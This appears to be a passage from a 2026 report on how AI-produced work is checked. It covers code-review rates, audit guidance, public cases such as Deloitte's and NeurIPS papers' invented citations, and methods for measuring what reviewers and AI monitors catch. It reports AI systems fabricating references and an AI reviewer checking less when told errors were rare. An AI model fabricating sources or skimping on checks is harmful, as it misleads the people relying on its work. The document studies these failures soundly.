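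The firms described these practices in the second quarter of 2024, when they used generative AI only for aids such as chatbots. By July 2026, some firms were using it to carry out audit procedures and write audit documentation, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026). The FRC's inspectors had seen little of this in the audits they examined over the previous year, and more often saw other AI techniques, such as software that scores transactions or matches them to evidence.

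The FRC still plans to review how the largest firms control and monitor generative AI, so it is unclear whether those firms have started to measure its effect on quality. Audit quality was broadly stable, and the largest firms continued to improve. This is mildly reassuring about the older tools, but the inspected audits made too little use of generative AI to show much about its effect.

In March 2026, the FRC also issued its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, which says monitoring "may provide valuable information" and leaves much of the detail to firms' judgment. It does give useful advice on reviewing. If an AI system lists the main risks in an audit, for example, the reviewer might draw up their own list and compare the two. This takes longer than reading the AI's list and agreeing with it, but it gives the reviewer a chance to notice an omission.

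In one of the guidance's examples, an AI tool searches contracts for leases and summarises what it finds. An auditor might mistake the output for a summary of the whole contract and miss another obligation that the company should have set money aside for. The tool worked correctly, so testing it on leases would not reveal the problem.

The guidance also allows firms to review a tool's output less extensively if the tool consistently does well in testing and staff know how to use it. This is sensible only for errors that the tests cover.

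Investigators may find more traces of informal checks than audit files contain. Clyde & Co's *Financial Reporting Council Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the FRC now routinely obtains Microsoft Teams and WhatsApp messages during investigations. These might include a junior auditor's question to a colleague. But investigations follow suspected failures, so the messages would be a poor sample of questions that prevented failures.

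### Who reviews AI-written code

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 61% had no recorded review. Much of this figure reflects which projects received the code. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, the AI-written ones were slightly more likely to get a review.

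The next table covers only those projects. The percentages are shares of all pull requests, calculated from the counts that Duma and colleagues report.

| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human comments per 100 pull requests, excluding commands to software | 43 | 74 |

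People took part in reviewing almost the same share of AI-written code as of human-written code, but they wrote far fewer comments on the AI-written code. About a quarter of those comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error. Even the last row overstates how much people evaluated the code, because it includes remarks like "thanks" and "looks good to me".

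When a code change has no recorded review, the programmer who gave the agent its task may still have read the code before submitting it. This may be a good check, since the programmer knows what the change is for. But a programmer who asked for the wrong thing may well miss the mistake, and nobody else has read the code.

Projects seem to have become more careful since agents arrived. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that among projects with agent-written pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. In projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Maintainers may be choosing what to review according to risk, which is a reasonable use of limited time. Leaving tests unreviewed is slightly worrying, however,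 because a weak test can let later errors through.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 44.3% of 230 agent-written pull requests merged by larger projects in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor. The sample is too small to rank the agents reliably, and the differences may depend on who uses each agent and for what.

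*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 68.4% of agent-written pull requests that only humans had reviewed, against 45.2% of those that only AI had reviewed. Human reviewers may help improve the code, but maintainers may also ignore changes they don't want and leave them to the AI reviewer, which would produce the same gap even if human comments did no good.

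Reviewers may look for different things in AI-written code than in human-written code. Maintainability was the main concern in older records of code review, but *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Haider and Zimmermann in which the most common comments on agents' pull requests were about whether the code worked correctly. AI-generated code can also take more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding by Zhong and colleagues that it went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

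### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence from inside a business comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The company met that target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

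Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the pull requests were larger. Automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Review can continue this way without anyone really checking the code, though a silent approval may also mean that the reviewer read good code and had nothing to add.

The share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat, and so did fixes after merging. This is some of the best evidence that a company can reduce human review without an obvious rise in faults. Newer AI models and automated reviewers may have caught what human reviewers no longer did. Many of the earlier reviews may also have caught little.

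Even if the reversal rate stays flat, merging twice as many changes leaves the company's customers and engineers with about twice as many reversals to cope with. The rate also mostly measures problems that somebody notices and can undo. Code that works but that nobody can follow rarely gets reversed, and the problem might appear only when someone tries to change it. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on how much staff could use the tools, so others may not get the same results.

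### Conflicting figures on defects

Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) is much gloomier. Faros, which runs a platform that tracks engineering work, analysed two years of data from 22,000 developers. Osmani explains in *Agentic Code Review* that the figures show changes as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Median review time rose more than fivefold, and 31% more pull requests were merged without any review. The 31% is a relative increase, so a team that used to merge 10% of its changes unreviewed would now merge about 13% that way.

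Faros also reports 28.7% more bugs and 242.7% more incidents (failures in software already in use) per pull request. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the 57.9% rise in monthly incidents that Faros also reports. If both figures described the same teams, those teams would have merged less than half as many pull requests as before, yet Osmani reports that developers merged considerably more. Faros may have used different groups of teams for the two figures, or averaged them differently. The 242.7% figure should not be used to estimate how much damage AI code does.

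The smaller rise in bugs is more plausible, but it could have several causes. Pull requests became 51% larger, so each one could contain more bugs. Teams that used AI heavily may also have taken on more ambitious work or recorded bugs more thoroughly. Neither Faros nor He and colleagues compared randomly chosen teams that kept human review with teams that dropped it, so their data can't separate errors that AI introduced from errors that reviewers would once have caught.

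Averages across AI tools may also hide large differences between them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents with human programmers and found that, on several measures of quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the humans. A team that switches to a better agent might see fewer defects without changing how it reviews code.

### Rewrites too large to read

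Two rewrites in 2026 were far too large for one person to review line by line. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes rewriting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in another programming language. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the rewrite took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. To read that much code in 11 eight-hour days, the engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute.

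GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) in the newsletter Engineer's Codex. The engineer said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

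At these speeds, only automatic checks could have covered all the code. Rewrites suit such checks unusually well because an engineer can give the old and new programs the same input and see whether the outputs match. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a working program, also catches many common memory errors before the program can run.

The engineer could still decide how to divide up the work, look into failed tests and read the riskiest parts. GitHub's engineer also had colleagues to ask. Google's rules for ordinary changes aim to ensure that a second person understands every line before it goes into use, but neither project could have done that.

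The new version is supposed to do the same things as the old program, so most questions about what to build are also already answered. These projects are therefore a poor guide to new features. If a programmer asks an agent for a new billing function and forgets about refunds, there is no earlier function to compare it with. Comparing versions would also miss any old bug that both programs share, and would not show whether the next engineer can understand the new code.

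### Longer queues for human checkers

Reviews can fall behind when people have to check much more work than usual, as happened with security warnings at GitHub in 2026. Maintainers publish warnings about flaws in their code, and GitHub reviews these warnings for its main database. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found that the median gap between publication and review was 0.4 days for warnings from January 2026, 5.7 days for those from May and 41.4 days for those from September. GitHub has blamed a sharp rise in volume. In May it reviewed 1,560 warnings, more than five times as many as in a typical month.

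The dates alone cannot show how much of this rise came from AI. The queue may be long because reviewers are still reading properly, so it does not mean that they have become careless. But users have to wait longer for a reviewed warning, and a count of missed errors does not include that delay.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. It described the limit in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

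Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate grew by only about 1%. It might have grown faster without the limit. A cap on each person does little if the growth comes from more people submitting. It also treats a careful researcher with three finished papers the same as someone who generated three in an afternoon.

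Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

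A longer list of untested ideas is not necessarily bad, since scientists can choose the best ones and ignore the others. The survey also relies on scientists' own estimates. It would be more worrying if scientists shortened their tests to keep up, which a question about the size of the backlog cannot show.

### Doctors who go back to working without AI

If AI drafts most of the work, people may also get worse at checking it. The FRC's guidance mentions that firms could lose human expertise over time, but leaves that risk outside its scope. The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves.

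*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI at the end of 2021. All 19 doctors were experienced.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
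| Without AI, before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). That would mean finding adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. One explanation is that doctors had come to rely on the software's marks and searched less carefully when it was off.

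But the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Critics such as Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London point out that this heavier workload could explain the fall, because tired or hurried doctors miss more. The patients may also have differed in ways other than age and sex.

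The result with AI gives some support to these objections. After the software arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than doctors without it had found a few months earlier. Since the software is supposed to raise detection, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors had less time. The result does not rule out a loss of skill, which could have affected examinations with AI too.

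Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill they had built over many years. They may instead have paid less attention on days without AI, and that habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Researchers could test this by turning the software off for several weeks to see whether detection recovered, and by comparing the doctors with colleagues who had the same workload but had never used the software.

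## AI errors that reached clients and readers

Letters, company statements and news reports describe a few AI errors from 2025 and 2026 in enough detail to show which checks failed, which workplace averages rarely do.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The final report, dated July 4, 2025, cited two nonexistent books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Paoli (2025) reports that it also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

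Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. Near the end of the project, staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool for two small jobs, shortening a summary of a court case and completing and formatting the citations. For the second job, they gave the tool the draft citations and the full list of sources. Formatting sounds like clerical work, so reviewers may not have expected it to add books. A program could have flagged any title in the finished citations that was not on the source list.

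Deloitte had trained everyone on the team to review AI output against the source materials. In its first letter, Deloitte said that staff reviewed the output and "corrected some errors" but missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) wrote in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The first letter suggests that reviewers missed the errors, while the second suggests that they skipped part of the review. Either way, nobody seems to have looked up Crawford's books, which the report cited on six pages.

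The client had little reason to look for AI errors in the text either. Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that the client had agreed to Deloitte using AI to analyse computer code, but did not know that Deloitte had also used it on the text. Deloitte acknowledged that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI.

Christopher Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, identified numerous errors, according to the news site SightsIn Plus. A welfare academic took the problem to a journalist, who contacted the department on August 22, seven weeks after the date on the report. Crawford confirmed that the books did not exist, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. The invented books were implausible in context to someone who knew the field.

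A checker with no knowledge of welfare law could have exposed the books by looking up each title. Looking up titles would have helped less with another citation, to a real article by Terry Carney. It could have shown that the report gave the wrong title, but the report also cited the article, which is about automation and conditions on welfare payments, in support of a principle of software design. A checker who only corrected the title would have left that error in place.

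The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a full review, and the firm delivered a corrected version in September, maintaining that the findings and recommendations had not changed. The department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026 but does not describe them.

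### The invented reading list

On May 18, 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times published a summer supplement that included a list of recommended books. The supplement also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer. More than half of the books were fake, according to Fortune (2025). The list credited them to real authors, and its first entry was "Tidewater Dreams" by Isabel Allende, who never wrote it. The supplement's writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for research and did not check the results. He told 404 Media, in *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, that he couldn't believe he had missed something so obvious.

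The Sun-Times had bought the supplement from King Features, a content distributor owned by Hearst. FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list* quotes King Features as having "a strict policy" against using AI to create content. Any editing the company did to enforce that policy did not catch the list. The newspaper's owner, Chicago Public Media, told 404 Media that nobody there had reviewed the supplement. A spokesman quoted in Willison (2025) said it had not reviewed earlier King Features supplements either, mainly because they came from a newspaper publisher.

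Connecticut Public (2025) reports that the Sun-Times had announced two months earlier that 20% of its staff had accepted buyouts. The buyouts probably don't explain the missing check. The newspaper had been trusting its supplier for years, so the departing staff had probably not been doing that check before they left.

The error was discovered only after the supplement was printed. A checker could have caught it beforehand by looking up a few of the titles in a library catalogue. Since at least half the titles were fake, looking up three at random would have given the checker at least a seven in eight chance of finding a fake.

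### Invented references in conference papers

Peer reviewers know much more about their subject than a newspaper's supplement buyer does, but they also let invented titles through. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 invented citations in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One citation gives its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others". The team scanned 4,841 accepted papers, and at least three reviewers had read each of the 53. GPTZero sells the software that found the citations, so it has an interest in the result, but anyone can check the list.

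That invented citation is a plain error. The NeurIPS board said it had instructed reviewers to flag invented citations (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). Many reviewers probably concentrated on the argument and skipped the references.

Most of the other citations were harder to spot. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 66 of the 100 as wholly invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details, such as a real paper with the wrong authors. Some had a working link to an unrelated paper, which could reassure a reviewer who clicked on it without reading the title. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, think that only readers who know the cited work closely are likely to notice such errors. They found invented references in 20 papers from three language-technology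 conferences in 2024, and in 275 from the same conferences in 2025.

Journals do not reliably catch these errors later, even though corrections to references were the largest group of changes in Blackwell's comparison of manuscripts and published articles. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 2,241 biology manuscripts with untraceable references from a preprint site to publication, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published articles.

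*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) puts the cost of checking references by program at about $0.04 per paper, or roughly $210 for all 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted. In its scan, about one in twenty of the conference's 2025 papers had at least two references that were probably invented. GPTZero's rate was 1%, but the two counts used different methods, and GPTZero published only 100 of the hundreds of cases it says it found.

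False alarms are the main drawback. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five free tools on 104 references they had checked by hand.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

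At RefChecker's false-alarm rate, a flawless paper with 40 references would get about 20 warnings, and an editor who saw that a few times might stop reading the warnings. The rate may be much lower in ordinary use. The test references came from only three documents, and the bad ones included mistakes as small as a wrong venue. When Russinovich and colleagues used the same tool with a strict definition of invented references, it usually classified fewer than 1% of references as invented.

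People can deal with false alarms if there are not too many. Sakai and colleagues' program flagged 2,950 papers, and the three of them confirmed at least one invented reference in 295. ACL, one of the conferences they studied, also combined a program with human checks in 2026. After reviewers had identified many false references in submissions, a program checked the final versions of the accepted papers, and senior organisers confirmed its findings. They rejected more than 100 papers with invented references before publication. GPTZero says that EMNLP, another of the conferences, now uses GPTZero's software to check every reference in every submission.

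Rejecting a paper over a false reference may be too harsh. The NeurIPS board argues that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper, since an author may have given an AI system a partial citation and asked for a formatted one. Deloitte's staff did something similar. Authors can also copy a false reference from a database in good faith. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a paper that does not exist, so looking it up there could have wrongly confirmed it.

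Looking up a citation also doesn't show whether a real paper supports the claim attached to it, which was the more serious problem with Deloitte's use of Carney. Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of error more common than invented titles and harder to detect. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) describes a similar limitation in current tools and recommends that people spot-check claims against their sources.

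### An outage at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon responded to reports that AI-written code had caused several outages on its shopping site. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon nevertheless says the cause was unrelated to AI, and blames systems that let an engineer's mistake have too wide an effect. But Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about those incidents. Amazon's statement is therefore better evidence about the one incident it describes than about how often AI contributed to outages.

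The AI tool may have correctly summarised a wiki that was out of date, and a program that checked whether the page existed would have found no error. A warning about the page's age might have helped, but old pages are often still right. A colleague who knew that the system had changed would probably have been the most useful check. Amazon did not say in its statement whether anyone reviewed the engineer's plan, or who first noticed the problem.

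After an earlier incident, Amazon did make peer review mandatory for access to live systems, among other safeguards. In December 2025, an interruption had affected a service that customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times attributed it to AI, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls.

### Errors that never become public cases

Except for Amazon's outage, these cases mainly involve titles that anyone can look up. Such errors may become public more often because they are easier to prove. A journalist can ask Crawford whether she wrote a book and get a definite answer. If Deloitte had overlooked a fault in the welfare system, an outsider would have had much more trouble proving it. Public cases therefore probably overstate how many AI errors a simple look-up would catch.

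People made similar mistakes before AI. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) reports that in 2012 the Sun-Times and the Chicago Tribune stopped using articles from Journatic, a supplier accused of plagiarism and fake bylines. Authors have long garbled references too. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, found that only 30 of 464 suspicious references were verifiably invented.

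But those 30 all appeared in papers from 2025 and 2026. Zhao and colleagues allowed for ordinary mistakes by measuring how many references were untraceable before language models became common and counting only the increase since then. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. An audit in The Lancet, which Badalova and Mayr summarise, found invented references in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. These counts are much better evidence of an increase than a collection of examples.

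Neither the counts nor the cases show how many errors reviewers caught. Deloitte's reviewers corrected some, but the firm did not say how many. If they missed five, the published report would look the same whether they had corrected 45 others, a catch rate of 90%, or only one, a catch rate of 17%.

Successful checks occasionally become public when someone writes about them. *Stop trying to review AI's code faster* (Rousseau, 2026) describes an AI agent that helped the software company Rootly move the settings that turn features on and off to a new provider. Partway through, the agent changed the wrong setting in the wrong system because it lacked information about which provider the company was using then. A feature stayed broken for hours before staff noticed, but only in a test version of the product.

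## How to measure what is lost when a check is removed

If two checks each catch 80% of errors and miss errors independently, 4% get through both, because the second misses a fifth of the 20% that the first missed. If the second instead misses 70% of what the first missed, 14% of errors get through.

Two checks can each catch 80% of errors and still miss many of the same ones. Suppose that out of 100 errors, the second check misses 14 of the 20 that the first missed and 6 of the 80 that the first caught. Then 14% of errors escape both checks, compared with 4% if the checks missed errors independently. A company that measured each check separately would get 80% for both in either case.

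If the company drops the second check, 20 errors in 100 escape whether the two checks' misses were independent or overlapping. But the second check had 16 unique catches if the misses were independent, and only 6 if they overlapped. Overlap makes a pair of checks weaker than it looks, but it also reduces what is lost when one is removed.

### Why an AI checker may share the writer's blind spots

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two checks with miss rates *m₁* and *m₂*:

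share missed by both = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here *r* is the correlation between the two checks' misses, which is 0 if they are independent. If each check misses 20% of errors, the formula gives 4% plus 16% times *r*. A correlation of 0.25 doubles the share of errors that escape both checks, from 4% to 8%, and the 14% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63.

AI systems trained on much of the same text may have picked up the same misconceptions. They may also be given the same incomplete information. If a newer scan is missing from the folder that both the AI writer and the AI reviewer receive, the reviewer cannot detect the omission, however different the two models are.

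Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 open models judge whether statements were true. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false statements on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.25. In a version of the test that read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, pairing models from different developers lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, shared errors rose slightly. Shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so for a company choosing an AI checker, the checker's accuracy probably matters more than who made it.

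Adding AI reviewers also helps less than their number suggests. If *k* reviewers have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten is worth about 3.5. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, so better models may make fewer errors but share more of them.

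The same pattern appears in the errors that Litvak planted in psychology papers. The general AI models together missed nine of the 100 errors. If the nine model settings on the leaderboard had missed errors independently, all nine would have missed only about one error in 2,000. Several settings used the same model, but much of the overlap probably arose because some errors are hard for anyone to find.

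People share blind spots for that reason too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors. But the human figure comes from earlier research on other questions, and one of the models was GPT-4o, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A model can also catch many of its own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers asked models to look for security flaws in 89 pieces of insecure code that the same models had written. The models recognised 70 of them (79%) as insecure. Looking for flaws is a different task from writing code, so a review can still be useful when the same model wrote the code. But all 89 pieces were insecure, so a model that called all code insecure would have scored 100%.

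*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection. It concedes that the writer and reviewer may have the same blind spots and recommends using several independent agents. The results from panels of judges suggest that such agents would be less independent than they look.

The best way to measure what a particular workflow would lose without its second check is to test that check on errors the first one missed. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) did this in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, using 90 AI-written code changes that had passed their tests. After applying stricter tests and rechecking the labels, they classified 55 changes as wrong and 35 as correct. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort rejected 30 of the wrong changes and two of the correct ones. Smaller models and lower effort settings caught fewer of the wrong changes.

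If one in six changes is wrong before review, a review like this cuts the share of wrong changes among those accepted from 16.7% to 8.8%. That is a useful improvement for about 12 cents a review, but the reviewer still let through nearly half of the wrong changes. Some of those may have been acceptable, because for 32 of the 55, the original problem report may not have required what the stricter test checked. Shen and colleagues did not have people review the same changes, so their results cannot show what a human reviewer would have added.

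### Logging who noticed each error

The simplest way to start is to keep a log of corrections. Whoever corrects a piece of work records the type of error, who or what introduced it, who noticed it, what drew their attention to it, and who fixed it. The large UK audit firms had not formally measured how automated tools affected audit quality when the Financial Reporting Council examined them, and they could start with a log like this.

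*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs such a log from complete transcripts of three sessions at an X-ray facility at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One scientist directed a team of AI agents that ran the instrument, analysed the images and chose where to measure next.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
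| Errors corrected | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Introduced by the scientist | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| First noticed by the scientist | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| Fixed by the scientist | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Involved two or more participants | 53 | 110 | 85 |

The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text in the transcripts but was the first to notice 57 of the 392 errors (15%). A log that recorded only who fixed each error would have listed the scientist once.

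In the third session, the agents set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist checked what the instrument had actually done by looking at a plot of the results, and saw that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. An agent then found and corrected the fault in the program. Agents also caught the scientist's errors, such as when the lead agent noticed that the scientist had named the wrong data folder.

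Luthra and colleagues used an AI model to identify and link the events, and people who checked samples of the resulting chains confirmed 62% to 86% of them. The log covers only one scientist at one facility, and it counts a typing mistake the same as a fault that wastes an hour of measurements. It also doesn't show whether an agent would eventually have noticed the grid, so at most 57 of the recorded errors are ones that only the scientist would have caught. Offices that use AI agents may already have transcripts like these, but they won't include remarks that colleagues make in person.

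### Planting errors in routine work

Unlike a log, planted errors give a catch rate, as in the BMJ's trial, and a company can use them in its ordinary work:

1. Choose the types of error that matter most, and start with work that somebody has already verified.
2. Insert the errors and keep a private list of them.
3. Mix the altered work with clean work and send it through the usual checks.
4. Count the planted errors that each check reports and the false alarms it raises on clean work.
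5. Remove every planted error before anyone uses the work.

To count the errors that only one check catches, the company has to run every check on every planted error, including those another check has already caught. If it gives the same 100 errors to the automatic tests and the human reviewer, it can count those that only the reviewer reported. With 100 errors and a catch rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a reviewer who approves everything unread, but not to detect small differences between good reviewers.

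Reviewers who expect many errors may read more carefully than usual, which is a reason to keep planted errors rare. An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows how much expectations can matter, though the reviewer was an AI model. The model checked short briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when Lijo told it the true rate. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs with the understated rate and in none with the true rate.

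### Fully reviewing a sample of approved work

Planted errors cannot reveal a type of error that nobody thought to plant. To find such errors, a company can take a random sample of the work its AI system approved and have an expert review each item from the original sources. The lung screening provider uses this method when it gives 5% of its negative scans to different radiologists.

Suppose an AI system approves 10,000 invoices, and an expert checks a random sample of 200 of them and finds errors in 4. The best estimate is that 2% of the approved invoices, or about 200, are wrong. But because the sample contains only four invoices with errors, the true number could plausibly be from about 50 to 500.

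Reviews that find no errors can show that the error rate is probably low, but not that it is zero. As a rule of thumb, a company that wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below some level has to review a number of items equal to 3 divided by that level, and find no errors in any of them. Lijo works out a case in which a missed error leads to ten hours of lost time and a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error when there is one. Reviewing then stops being worthwhile once the AI's error rate falls below about 0.85%. Establishing that the rate is that low would take 352 reviews that find no errors.

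*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) uses expert reviews to decide which work can skip human review. One AI system answers a question, another scores the answer, and experts judge a sample of the answers that pass. A statistical test then selects a minimum score and a maximum number of attempts. On questions about financial reports, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as the experts judged a larger sample. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, well under the 5% limit. People still had to handle three-quarters of the questions, and a company using this method would need new expert reviews if it changed the AI or the kind of question.

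The errors an expert can find in the sample depend on which sources the expert is allowed to consult. In SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, state auditors take a random sample of households every month, re-examine their files, interview the recipients again and collect new information. They also record the cause of each payment error they find, including whether it came from something missing from the file.

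*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used these data to simulate a system in which AI flags possible errors in application files and staff check the flags before the state pays. The AI could flag wages that a caseworker had typed incorrectly, since the file would contain the pay slip, but not income from a job the applicant had never mentioned.

The simulation covered 27 jurisdictions whose payment error rates were at least 6%, the level at which states will have to pay part of the benefits themselves.

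| Which applications staff checked | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| Those with AI flags | 19 |
| Those that a statistical model rated riskiest | 25 |
| AI flags first, then the riskiest of the rest | 26 |

In Massachusetts, staff could check every flag and still not reach the target, because too many errors left no trace in the files. Relying on the risk ratings typically took about seven times as much staff time as combining the two methods. So AI flags can save a lot of work even though they reveal only some errors.

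Chohlas-Wood assumed, without running an AI system on any files, that AI would flag 80% of the errors it could detect and that 80% of its flags would be right. The assumption about which errors AI could detect mattered even more. Changing it raised from 14 to 27 the number of jurisdictions that AI flags alone could bring below 6%. A state could improve on that assumption by running an AI system on files that its auditors have already reviewed in full.

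### Estimating unseen errors from two reviewers

When two people review the same work independently, the overlap between the errors they find gives a rough idea of how many both missed. El Emam and Laitenberger explain that biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers first applied it to software inspection in 1992.

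Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so presumably found about half of all the errors. If 30 is half, there are 60 in total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about 10 remain unseen. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to about 70.

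The calculation assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. If they tend to miss the same errors, the estimate is too low. Suppose the work also contains 20 errors that neither reviewer could have recognised. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 60, but 30 errors would remain undetected instead of 10.

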